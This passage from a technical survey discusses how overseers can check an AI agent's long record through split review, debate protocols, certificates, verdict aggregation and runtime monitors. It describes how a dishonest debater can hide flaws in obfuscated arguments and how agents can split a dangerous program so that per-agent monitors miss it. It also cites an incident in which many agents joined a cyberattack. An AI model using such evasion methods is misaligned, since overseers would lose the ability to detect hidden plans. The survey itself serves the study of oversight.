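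Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with a search for a single violation. If the company asks three people about each of a million actions, changing two of the three million answers can still reverse the verdict.

They also have a protocol for a black box that is itself a polynomial of low degree. It needs only one query and is secure against any cheater with realistic computing power. Human judgment is unlikely to be such a polynomial, but anyone can convert a database into one. A company could therefore have someone it trusts encode the agent's record, then check exact calculations about the record with a single lookup. Interpreting the agent's actions would still require judgment.

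### Small labels that everyone checks

In a locally checkable proof, every worker runs a check, but each check needs only a small part of the certificate. Göös and Suomela (2016), in *Locally checkable proofs in distributed computing*, study networks in which each node gets a label and can see only the labels near it. If the claim is true, there must be labels that every node accepts, and if it is false, at least one node must reject, whatever the labels are.

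The size of the labels depends on the claim. One bit per node is enough to prove that a network splits into two groups with connections only between the groups, because the bit can record the node's group. Proving that no such split exists needs labels that grow with $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Some other claims need labels of about $n^2$ bits. *Survey of Distributed Decision* (2016) notes that large enough labels can certify every property. Such a label can hold a map of the entire network, but every node then has to evaluate the whole map, so splitting the work gains nothing.

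Small labels are enough to answer one of the hardest questions from the last section, whether money could have moved from account $s$ to account $t$. A summary of half the record needed 6.25 million bits. Suppose instead that the agent marks every account that money from $s$ could have reached. Each worker checks that no payment in their piece goes from a marked account to an unmarked one, and the company checks that $s$ is marked and $t$ is not. If all the checks pass, no money from $s$ could have reached $t$, because any path between them would include a payment from a marked account to an unmarked one, which a worker would have rejected. The marks are the certificate, and they take one bit per account, or about 5,000 bits.

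Proving that a record contains no contradiction can require a certificate about as long as the summary it was meant to replace. Suppose an agent with $n$ customers wants to prove that it never quoted from a customer's file after telling her it had deleted the file. For each of the $2^n$ possible sets of customers, consider a record in which the agent tells exactly those customers in the left half that it deleted their files, and quotes from all the other customers' files in the right half. None of these records contains a contradiction. If two of them had the same certificate, the two workers would also accept the left half of one joined to the right half of the other. But at least one of the two ways of mixing the halves contains a contradiction. Each record therefore needs its own certificate, and at least one certificate must have $n$ bits or more.

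Proving that a contradiction *does* exist is much easier. Someone only has to point to the two statements, which takes about 40 bits in a record of a million actions. The agent has no reason to point them out, but an opponent might. *A hierarchy of local decision* (2016) shows that letting a second party dispute the labels can make them much smaller. For example, labels that prove a network is symmetric shrink from about $n^2$ bits to about $\log n$.

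### Debate between two models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems with an opponent of this kind. Two models, each rewarded only for winning, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave more true, useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers, and it works the same way for counting violations. Suppose Alice claims that the agent broke a rule 37 times, 20 times in the first half of the record and 17 in the second. Bob disputes the figure for the second half. Alice then divides her 17 between the two quarters of that half, and Bob picks the quarter he disputes. After 20 rounds they disagree about one action, and the judge only has to check that action and some additions. The debate follows one branch of the merge tree for a count instead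 of filling in the whole tree.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE with a judge who works in polynomial time, assuming that both models play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. Whether debate works in practice also depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

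Real models don't have unlimited computing power, and an honest debater who needs exponential time to win will lose. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this problem. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the full task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with $T$. However, the theorem assumes that the debaters can predict the judge's opinion of any step.

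Human judges also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a version for uncertain judgments. In one example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning. Alice might say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a given study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters and compares their answers with her estimate.

The number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in those judgments. If shifting every probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$, the number is proportional to $K^2$, so a small $K$ greatly reduces the human work. But suppose the company asks whether *any* of a million actions was a violation. If reviewers go from never flagging a harmless action to flagging one in a million, the chance of at least one flag in an innocent record rises from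 zero to 63%. $K$ is therefore more than 600,000, and the theorem's bound is hundreds of billions of judgments, far more than the million needed to judge every action once.

When the steps have definite answers, the judge has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge must read, again assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a circuit of $s$ gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, though Alice still has to write out a million values.

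*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in terms an AI model can follow, but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. The debaters would then have to go back to expanding one branch at a time.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Expanding one branch at a time works only if Bob knows which branch to choose. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

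Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice claims it has none, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says each range is empty. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody has published a fast way to do that for large numbers. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that is empty.

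Alice doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe in which a debater keeps choosing subclaims that are probably true if the main answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, then after enough of these subclaims at least one is almost certainly false, but nobody knows which.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments when the opponent can't find a flaw, because many correct arguments look the same. A dishonest opponent can always say there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if it has many flaws. The company faced the same limit when it checked 50 of 1,000 links.

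Obfuscation should matter less for the company's simpler questions, though this is an inference. If Alice miscounts the violations, a critic with enough computing power can read all million actions and find the one she got wrong. Obfuscation is a serious problem when someone can read the whole record and still not know which step of an argument is false. This might happen with an argument that the record contains no hidden plan.

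### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove the need to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, as before, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice chooses the subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In each round, she gains if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction. A human judge settles the last claim.

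Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate is about as good as any she could make, so on average she gains almost nothing, even if Bob never finds the false one.

The main theorem compares Alice's rewards for honesty and dishonesty. Let $d$ be the number of rounds and $\rho$ a measure of how fragile the argument is. If Alice knows the right answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable enough, she can earn an expected reward of at least

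$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on almost every question, whatever Bob does. For any strategy she might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as the designers like if they give Bob more computing power. An Alice who is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. Bob's cost grows only polynomially with the length of the question, but exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. With $q$ subclaims it contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

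Stability is the main restriction. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$, its conclusion flips with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer flips with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$ regardless of the number of studies.

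An argument is much more fragile when every step has to be right. If the conclusion needs all $q$ subclaims to be true, and each is false with probability $\varepsilon$, the conclusion can fail with probability $q\varepsilon$, so $\rho = q$. Suppose Alice defends the company's chain of 1,000 links by splitting it in half ten times. Each split has $\rho = 2$, so the reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 over ten rounds. The trainers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking links at random.

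Beth Barnes made a similar objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol. She wrote that the stability condition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, and that the protocol didn't solve the original examples of obfuscation. She was commenting on an early version with an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision fixed the error by changing the definition of stability. The new definition allows arguments in which every step must be right, but the calculation above shows that the protocol gains nothing from them.

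When an argument is unstable, Bob can win even if Alice is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol then rejects true claims instead of accepting false ones. In the company's case, an innocent agent may therefore have no way to clear itself.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It shows that training should reward a model for answering correctly, but not that the judge will reach the right verdict in any one debate. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and it constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody has those answers in a real case, so training would have to find him some other way.

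In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both roles on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. However, each model had only a billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so this is weak evidence about larger models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a trained system is safe, relies on a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also lists protection against judges' systematic errors as an open question.

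The theorem also assumes that the two debaters have similar knowledge. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if he can see her thoughts or context and the two models are similar. He added that this fails if she is a much stronger or very different model. An agent that has carried out a hidden plan knows which of its actions served the plan, so a company using this protocol against it would need an estimator that knows as much as the agent.

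## Formal results on merging verdicts instead of data

Follow-up questions and certificates give an overseer details that a short summary leaves out. Factored evaluation often omits such details. A worker might read 1,000 actions and report only a judgment, such as "nothing wrong here", without the amounts or events behind it.

Suppose an agent may spend at most $100, and ten workers each review a tenth of its record. As a precaution, the company tells each worker to raise an alarm if the spending in their part reaches $20. The agent spends $12 in each part, so all ten workers report that the spending is fine, but the total is $120. Adding up the amounts would have caught the overspending, as with the $50,000 limit.

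No other threshold fixes this. Any threshold above $10 lets some overspending through, and any threshold of $10 or less flags some agents that spent less than $100. For example, ten reports of "under $10" prove that the total is under $100, but an agent that spent $11 in one piece and nothing in the others would be flagged. Rounded amounts work much better, because if each worker rounds up to the next whole dollar, the total is never too low and is too high by less than $10.

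### Adding up evidence

Workers can also lose information when they judge how suspicious a piece looks. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a claim. A ratio of 4 for a hidden plan means that the finding is four times as probable if the agent has a plan as if it doesn't. Suppose the company starts with odds of 1 to 9 that there is a plan, which is a probability of 10%, and two workers each report a finding with a ratio of 4. If the reports are independent given the truth, the ratios multiply:

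$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{16}{9}$$

Odds of 16 to 9 are a probability of 64%. Independence given the truth means that once you know whether there is a plan, one report doesn't help predict the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so workers can add up evidence the way they add up payments. Order and grouping don't matter, and a worker who found no evidence either way contributes zero.

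A yes-or-no verdict would lose this evidence. One finding with a ratio of 4 raises the probability from 10% to only 31%, so each worker would report that there is probably no plan. Yet the two findings together make a plan more likely than not. Reporting the probability is better, but merging the reports correctly then requires knowing the starting odds. Multiplying the two workers' odds of 4 to 9 counts the low starting odds twice and gives 16%.

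Now suppose both workers read the same complaint, which a customer sent and the agent later forwarded. There is only one finding, so the right answer is 31%, and adding the two reports counts it twice. Logarithmic pooling is one merge that avoids this. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) uses it to model a neural network as a group of smaller agents. The method raises each probability to the power of a weight, multiplies the results and rescales them. Because the weights sum to one, two identical reports of 31% give 31%, which is far too low if the reports are independent.

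The merger receives the same two numbers in both cases, so no formula can be right in both. The workers would also have to name their sources so the merger can remove repeats. Naming sources doesn't help, though, if the workers are copies of one model and misread different documents in the same way.

Adding the logarithms also misses evidence that appears only when pieces are combined. In the earlier example of the ordered and delivered connectors, each worker would correctly report a ratio of 1, so the logarithms would add up to zero.

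"A hidden plan" can also mean any of many different plans. Suppose there are two possible plans, A and B, equally likely beforehand, and each of two workers has a finding with a ratio of 7 for one plan and 1 for the other. If both findings point to plan A, the combined ratio is the average of 49 and 1, which is 25, and the probability of a hidden plan is 74%. If one points to A and the other to B, the combined ratio is the average of 7 and 7, and the probability is 44%. If each worker reports only the average ratio, 4, the company can't distinguish these cases. Workers should therefore report a separate ratio for each plan, which means ten numbers each if there are ten possible plans.

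### When evidence has a summary of fixed size

A list of ratios no longer works if the unknown quantity can take any value in a range. Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about that quantity. Suppose the company wants to estimate the average and spread of the agent's response times, and assumes that the times follow a bell curve. The number of responses, the sum of the times and the sum of their squares are together sufficient, however many responses there are, and all three can be merged by adding.

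The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, identifies when this is possible. If a summary of fixed size is sufficient for any number of observations, then under the conditions below, the probability of an observation $x$ must have the form

$$p(x \mid \theta) = h(x)\,\exp\big(\eta(\theta) \cdot T(x) - A(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is one or more unknown quantities, and $T(x)$ is a fixed-length list of numbers. The sum of $T(x)$ over all observations is the sufficient summary. The factor $h$ depends only on the observation, and $\eta$ and $A$ depend only on $\theta$. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. For the bell curve, $T(x)$ consists of $x$ and $x^2$.

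The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the range of possible values doesn't depend on $\theta$. If response times were equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and an unknown maximum, the number of responses and the longest one would be enough, even though these distributions don't form an exponential family. In its usual form, the theorem covers continuous measurements and requires the summary to change smoothly with them, because otherwise a single number could store all the data in its digits.

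Outside exponential families, the summary can be as long as the data. For example, the Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve but produces far more extreme values, and the smallest sufficient summary for its centre is the whole sorted list of observations. An agent's actions also usually aren't independent draws from one distribution, because the agent reacts to what has already happened. A company therefore can't rely on the theorem to guarantee that a few totals keep all the evidence, though the theorem doesn't rule out approximate summaries.

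### Three reviewers and two premises

To reduce mistakes, a company may have several reviewers judge the same piece and then merge their votes. Suppose the agent broke a privacy rule if and only if a file was confidential and the agent sent it to an outsider. Three reviewers disagree:

| | Confidential? | Sent outside? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
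| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first discussed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which each of three premises has majority support but everyone rejects the conclusion.

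They prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. No voting rule can meet these three conditions and always produce a rational set of group judgments:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of judgments, as long as each reviewer's own set is rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if reviewers swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the reviewers' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

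A rational set is complete (it contains each statement under consideration or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains any statement under consideration that follows from the others in the set). The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that judges two unconnected statements, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

The table is enough to prove it for three reviewers. Two accept "confidential", two accept "sent outside" and two accept "no violation". By anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat all three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept "violation" by completeness, and that implies "confidential", which it has rejected. Adding pairs of reviewers, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, extends the proof to any odd number.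 For an even number, the same argument works if half accept both premises and half accept neither.

Giving the rule more judgments doesn't help, because it already has every reviewer's judgment on every statement. Using different rules for different statements can help. For example, the group could accept "confidential", "sent outside" or "violation" only if every reviewer does, and otherwise accept its negation. Its judgments would always be rational, but a single reviewer could clear the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List that rules out even this for statements with enough logical connections, such as comparisons among three or more options. If the group has to judge each statement separately and accept any judgment that all its members share, the only rule that always gives rational judgments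 is to copy one fixed reviewer.

The group can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions open. List and Pettit note that a group voting on $k$ questions can do this by accepting a statement only if more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support it. Fewer than $1/k$ of the members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all. Since that member's views are consistent, the accepted statements are too. With three reviewers and three questions, this rule requires unanimity, and the group in the table would not decide any of the questions.

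### Voting on premises or on conclusions

Another option is to let the votes on some questions determine the answers to others. The reviewers can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which gives "violation" in the table, or vote only on the conclusion, which gives "no violation".

Suppose each of three reviewers judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If the agent did break the rule, voting on premises catches the violation 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion 70%. If the file was confidential but the agent didn't send it outside, voting on premises gives a false alarm 9% of the time and voting on the conclusion 7%. Voting on premises catches more violations, but when violations are rare, voting on the conclusion can be right more often overall.

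Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to compare voting on premises with voting on the conclusion. The theorem shows that majorities of independent voters become more reliable as the group grows, if each voter is right more than half the time. Voting on premises is clearly better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If only the answer matters, they found that voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable, though voting on premises usually is. They also considered a version that takes account of the size of each majority, so the merging step again receives an amount instead of a verdict.

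De Clippel and Eliaz (2012) make a stronger case for voting on premises in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*. They prove that a finite group of rational voters with a common interest uses its information better this way, although the gain is usually marginal when many voters have independent opinions. Their voters can presumably take into account how rare violations are, but the reviewers in the example above don't.

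### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

In 2026, two papers proved that parts of an AI system that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera describes a system by its capabilities and the rules for which combinations of them produce others. A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability.

The proof needs only three capabilities. For example, the first could be reading customer files, the second sending messages outside the company, and the third, which is forbidden, leaking customer data. Leaking requires both of the others, so an agent with only one of them is safe, but two agents with one each can leak data together. This couldn't happen if every capability required only one other, because one of the agents could then reach alone anything the two could reach together.

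A counterexample this small is enough to disprove the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, but it doesn't show how often real systems fail this way. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation isn't new, and that security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine harmless permissions. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 runs from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents contained a step that required several capabilities at once. This shows that the conditions for such failures are common, but gives little evidence of how often they cause harm.

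Spera proves that failures like the one in the counterexample can be detected by pooling the agents' capabilities and checking the combined set once, in time proportional to the size of the list of rules. If each agent's reviewer reports only "safe", the merged review can miss such a failure. A list of each agent's capabilities is enough to catch it, just as the amounts were enough to find the agent that spent $120.

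Another of Spera's theorems, which states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, is wrong. In the three-capability example, adding either of the first two alone yields one capability, but adding both yields three. The error undermines the paper's guarantees for selecting capabilities one at a time, but not its main result.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves the stronger result that no scheme can certify agents one at a time so that two agents are safe together exactly when both are certified. In the proof, each sender transmits one fixed number, and each receiver does something dangerous only if it gets its own number. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so the scheme would have to certify all four agents. It would then wrongly count sender 1 as safe with receiver 1.

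A cautious scheme can still prevent all the danger by rejecting every receiver, but like the $10 threshold, it would also reject some harmless combinations. A receiver counts as safe on its own only because nobody sends it anything. Testing it with every possible number would reveal the dangerous number, but there may be too many to try.

Franco and Gershenson also distinguish what a monitor can compute from what it can observe. Suppose one agent runs the first half of a dangerous program and sends the result to another agent, which runs the second half. A monitor that watches only one agent sees a harmless program, even if it could recognise any dangerous program it saw in full. A monitor that reads both agents' records can put the halves together.

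But reading everything can take a lot of computation. Franco and Gershenson construct groups in which each agent follows a small fixed table that anyone can check completely, yet deciding whether the whole group is safe is PSPACE-complete. Spera's combined check is fast because capabilities in that model never disappear and the order of events doesn't matter.

Some evidence suggests the problem isn't confined to constructed examples. Franco and Gershenson cite an incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 90% of the agents active there took part in a cyberattack. Franco and Gershenson think the behaviour spread from agent to agent through the messages, but the incident doesn't prove that each agent would have been harmless alone.

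### When separate rules combine

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a position paper by Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), shows that running separate monitors together enforces all their rules if no two monitors watch the same events. Each monitor is a finite automaton that enforces one rule while the agent runs. The proof is a standard one for automata that run in parallel.

This is consistent with the counterexamples. Suppose one monitor limits which files the agent reads and another limits whom it writes to. Together they enforce both limits, but neither enforces a rule against sending a message after reading a secret, because each tracks only one of the two events. To enforce that rule, the company needs a monitor that tracks both reads and messages.

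Shared events cause trouble when monitors intervene. Suppose one monitor lets an agent delete a file once the agent has asked for a backup, and another blocks backups to outside servers. The agent asks for an outside backup, the second monitor blocks it, and the first still allows the deletion. The company loses the file even though both monitors worked as designed. Reviewers of a finished record don't have this problem, because they don't change the events they review. If each reviewer checks one rule against all the events relevant to that rule, an AND of their verdicts is exact even when the rules share events.

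For monitors that share events, Ng and colleagues recommend assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part's verdict is conditional on what the others do. The second monitor might guarantee that it never blocks a backup to an approved server. The first could then allow deletions only after a backup to such a server has been requested, provided nothing else can make the backup fail. Someone still has to check that each part's assumptions match the others' guarantees. According to Ng and colleagues, the work of checking can grow exponentially in general, though it stays manageable for monitors with few states. Even ten monitors with three states each have 59,049 possible combinations of states.

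## Experiments on tasks whose structure is known

The theorems assume that workers read their pieces correctly and that mergers follow the merge rule, but language models often fail at one or both. Researchers can measure how often they fail by using tasks whose right answer a program can compute, such as finding a number in a list. If a lossless merge exists for a task and the system still gets it wrong, the error comes from the models or their instructions, not from the task.

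### Short pieces against one long reading

Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Each model either read the whole input or worked on pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, with another copy of the same model merging the reports. The table shows the share of right answers for two of the models on the longest inputs:

| Task | Model | Whole input | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
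| Look up an entry | GPT-4o mini | 60% | 100% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 100% |
| Find the $k$th smallest or largest number | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 55% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 9% | 57% |
| Name a masked character in a script | GPT-4o mini | 19% | 18% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 17% |

Looking up an entry needs almost no communication in theory, and in this experiment splitting the input did not hurt performance. One model that almost always failed on the whole input did well once the input was split.

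The second task also merges exactly, as long as each worker reports its $k$ most extreme numbers. Perfect workers and a perfect merger would score 100%, so the missing 43 to 45 points come from the models or their instructions. Much of the loss probably comes from the workers, since GPT-4o mini found the right number in only 71% of 1,000-token lists. It still got 49% of the answers right when the input was split into about 128 pieces of that length. One likely reason is that missing a number does no harm unless that number is among the most extreme in the whole list. GPT-4o mini with a split input did better than the stronger GPT-4o with the whole list, which scored 33%.

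A model wrote the repaired instruction in the earlier example, to report the two smallest numbers instead of the second smallest. Xu and colleagues told a planner, Qwen2.5-72B, that the input was too long for one reader and asked it to write instructions for the workers and the merger. Scores were visibly lower when each worker received the original question instead. Xu and colleagues count this gap as a merging error, but by their own definitions a bad reporting format is a loss at the split.

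They conclude that the character task resists splitting because the clues depend on one another across the whole script. The scores are only weak evidence for this, since the models hardly did better with the script in one piece. Llama's score fell from 17% with pieces of 64,000 tokens to 4% with pieces of 1,000, which fits the explanation, but letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference. The reporting format may again be part of the problem. The merger might get more useful information if workers listed the evidence for each candidate instead of each naming one character.

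### Protocols fixed in advance

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the protocols from their proofs on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They decided beforehand which agent would send what to whom. They compared the protocols with majority voting, in which several copies of a model each read the whole input and the most common answer becomes the final one.

The recall test used a long document with one fact hidden in it. Voting became less accurate as the document grew, but when each worker searched one piece, accuracy stayed about the same at every length.

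In the state-tracking task, models had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Each piece of the string needs only a one-bit summary, and the merge is associative. Merging in a tree consistently beat the other methods, especially on long strings. A scheme in which one manager received all the workers' reports handled long strings better than voting but worse than the tree. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that using a single manager only moves the bottleneck, because the manager has to read a long list of reports.

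More voters would hardly have helped. Another of their theorems shows that if voters each read a string of length $N$ but reason for only about $\log N$ steps, the number of voters needed to determine its parity must grow exponentially in some fixed power of $N$. A merge tree takes about the same time with only $N$ agents. So voting can correct individual reading errors, but it can't replace merging.

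The third test asked questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", with up to 500 facts spread across the agents. The agents answered one step, announced the result and went on to the next. This generally beat voting, by a wider margin when there were more steps. It also took longer with each added step, as the theorems predict. Voting sometimes won on the shortest questions, which had four steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the chance of a mistake in each round mattered more there than the difficulty of searching a long list. The theorems don't account for this because they assume that agents never make mistakes.

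### Teams that organise themselves

In those experiments, people who already knew the task's structure wrote the protocol. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the agents work out the protocol themselves. They divided each input among 2 to 100 copies of a model and gave every copy a description of the task with some hints about its structure. The agents then chose whom to contact, what to send and when to submit an answer. Depending on the run, they could send direct messages, broadcast messages or share files.

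The benchmark has 30 tasks in three levels. At Level I, each agent can reduce its share to a partial result, and the partial results merge associatively. Finding a maximum and counting votes are examples. Level II tasks, such as running totals, depend mostly on what the neighbouring agents hold. At Level III, any agent may need data from any other, as when a team sorts a list or checks whether a network is connected. Liu and colleagues made 1,620 runs with three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The success rates, averaged over all team sizes and ways of communicating, were:

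| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.0% | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4% | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The theorems also imply that Level III is the hardest. A sorted list is as long as the input, so no short summary can replace it, and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved none of the Level III tasks with 50 or more agents. But the theorems don't explain the drop in success from Level I to Level II, since at both levels the number of messages needed is proportional to the number of agents. Part of the reason may be that order matters for a running total but not for a maximum.

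Level I tasks have an exact merge that works for any number of agents, yet DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on them fell from 85% with two agents to 41% with 100. The agents often chose a sensible structure. When 20 of them looked for a maximum, nearly all sent their results to the same agent without being told to. In another run, 100 agents computed a checksum using an operation that merges exactly in any order, but they submitted 12 different answers.

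Liu and colleagues went through the logs of about 300 runs, half of them successful, to find out what went wrong. In 37% of the runs, agents answered before they had enough data; one had contacted only 28 of 100 others. In 30%, the agents ended with different answers. In 29%, they had received all the data and still computed the wrong result, such as 619 instead of 620. Some runs had several of these problems.

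Their main conclusion is that agents are good at exchanging information and bad at combining it. They cite DeepSeek-V3.1's scores at Level I, which were 88% for partial correctness and 62% for success. However, answers close to the right one get partial credit, and an agent can come close without having all the data. The logs are better evidence. In them, agents sometimes failed to combine what they had, but more often they stopped too early.

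A company that reviews a record could prevent several of these failures. If a program waits for all the reports and passes them to a single agent to merge, no worker can end the review early and there are no rival verdicts. *SILO-BENCH* is also stricter than a review needs to be, because every agent has to submit the complete answer.

Liu and colleagues also gave the whole input to one agent. When the input was sized for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B solved 97% of the Level I tasks alone, and a team of two solved 82%. When it was sized for 100 agents, the single agent solved 20% and the team 10%. A single agent's performance is not always the upper limit for a team, though Liu and colleagues treat it as one. In Xu and colleagues' study, split systems found the right number about five times as often as the same models did alone. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison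 is rough, but a likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues gave workers fixed roles and told them what to report.

### Counting in one reading

A company could avoid these coordination problems by giving the whole record to one model, if it fits. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can count in that setting. The synthetic half of its benchmark, Oolong, consists of long collections of short texts, such as phone messages that are or aren't spam, each with a date and a user. The questions are about totals and comparisons, such as how many messages are spam or which label became more common after a certain date. The texts are easy to label by design, and Bertsch and colleagues removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong.

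All these questions would be simple for a team of workers, because counts merge by addition. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model could label each text and a program could then count the labels. Models that read the whole collection at once did much worse as it grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 to 62 out of 100, and GPT-5's fell from 86 to 46.

To find the cause, Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside each text, so that the models only had to find the relevant entries and count. The scores of four models rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the labels by addition, the most basic kind of merge, rather than from reading the texts.

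Some of the low scores reflect missing answers. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored only 23 at 128,000 tokens, mainly because it often called the task impossible and declined to try. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. On 45% of the questions at that length, Gemini 3 Pro reached its limit on reasoning tokens before answering. Models have also improved greatly since these came out in 2025, so the scores don't show what a current model could do. Comparisons between methods that use the same model are more likely to remain valid.

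The synthetic half of Oolong is tidier than an agent's record because its entries are already separate, each has one clear label, and nobody is trying to mislead the reader. The other half uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game, in sessions of four to five hours. The questions include how often the players rolled dice or cast a certain spell, which fans had already counted by hand. Players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later, or revise what happened. Partial counts therefore add up to the right total only if each event falls within one piece and the workers agree on what counts as one event.

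Gemini 3 Pro averaged 58 on the transcripts and GPT-5 averaged 47. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it had to search for relevant passages instead of reading the whole transcript. A search can find examples of an event, but it gives the wrong count if it misses even one.

### Letting a program do the merging

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the long text as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up, and send pieces to other model calls. The results also go into variables, so the code can count, sort or join them without the model reading them all.

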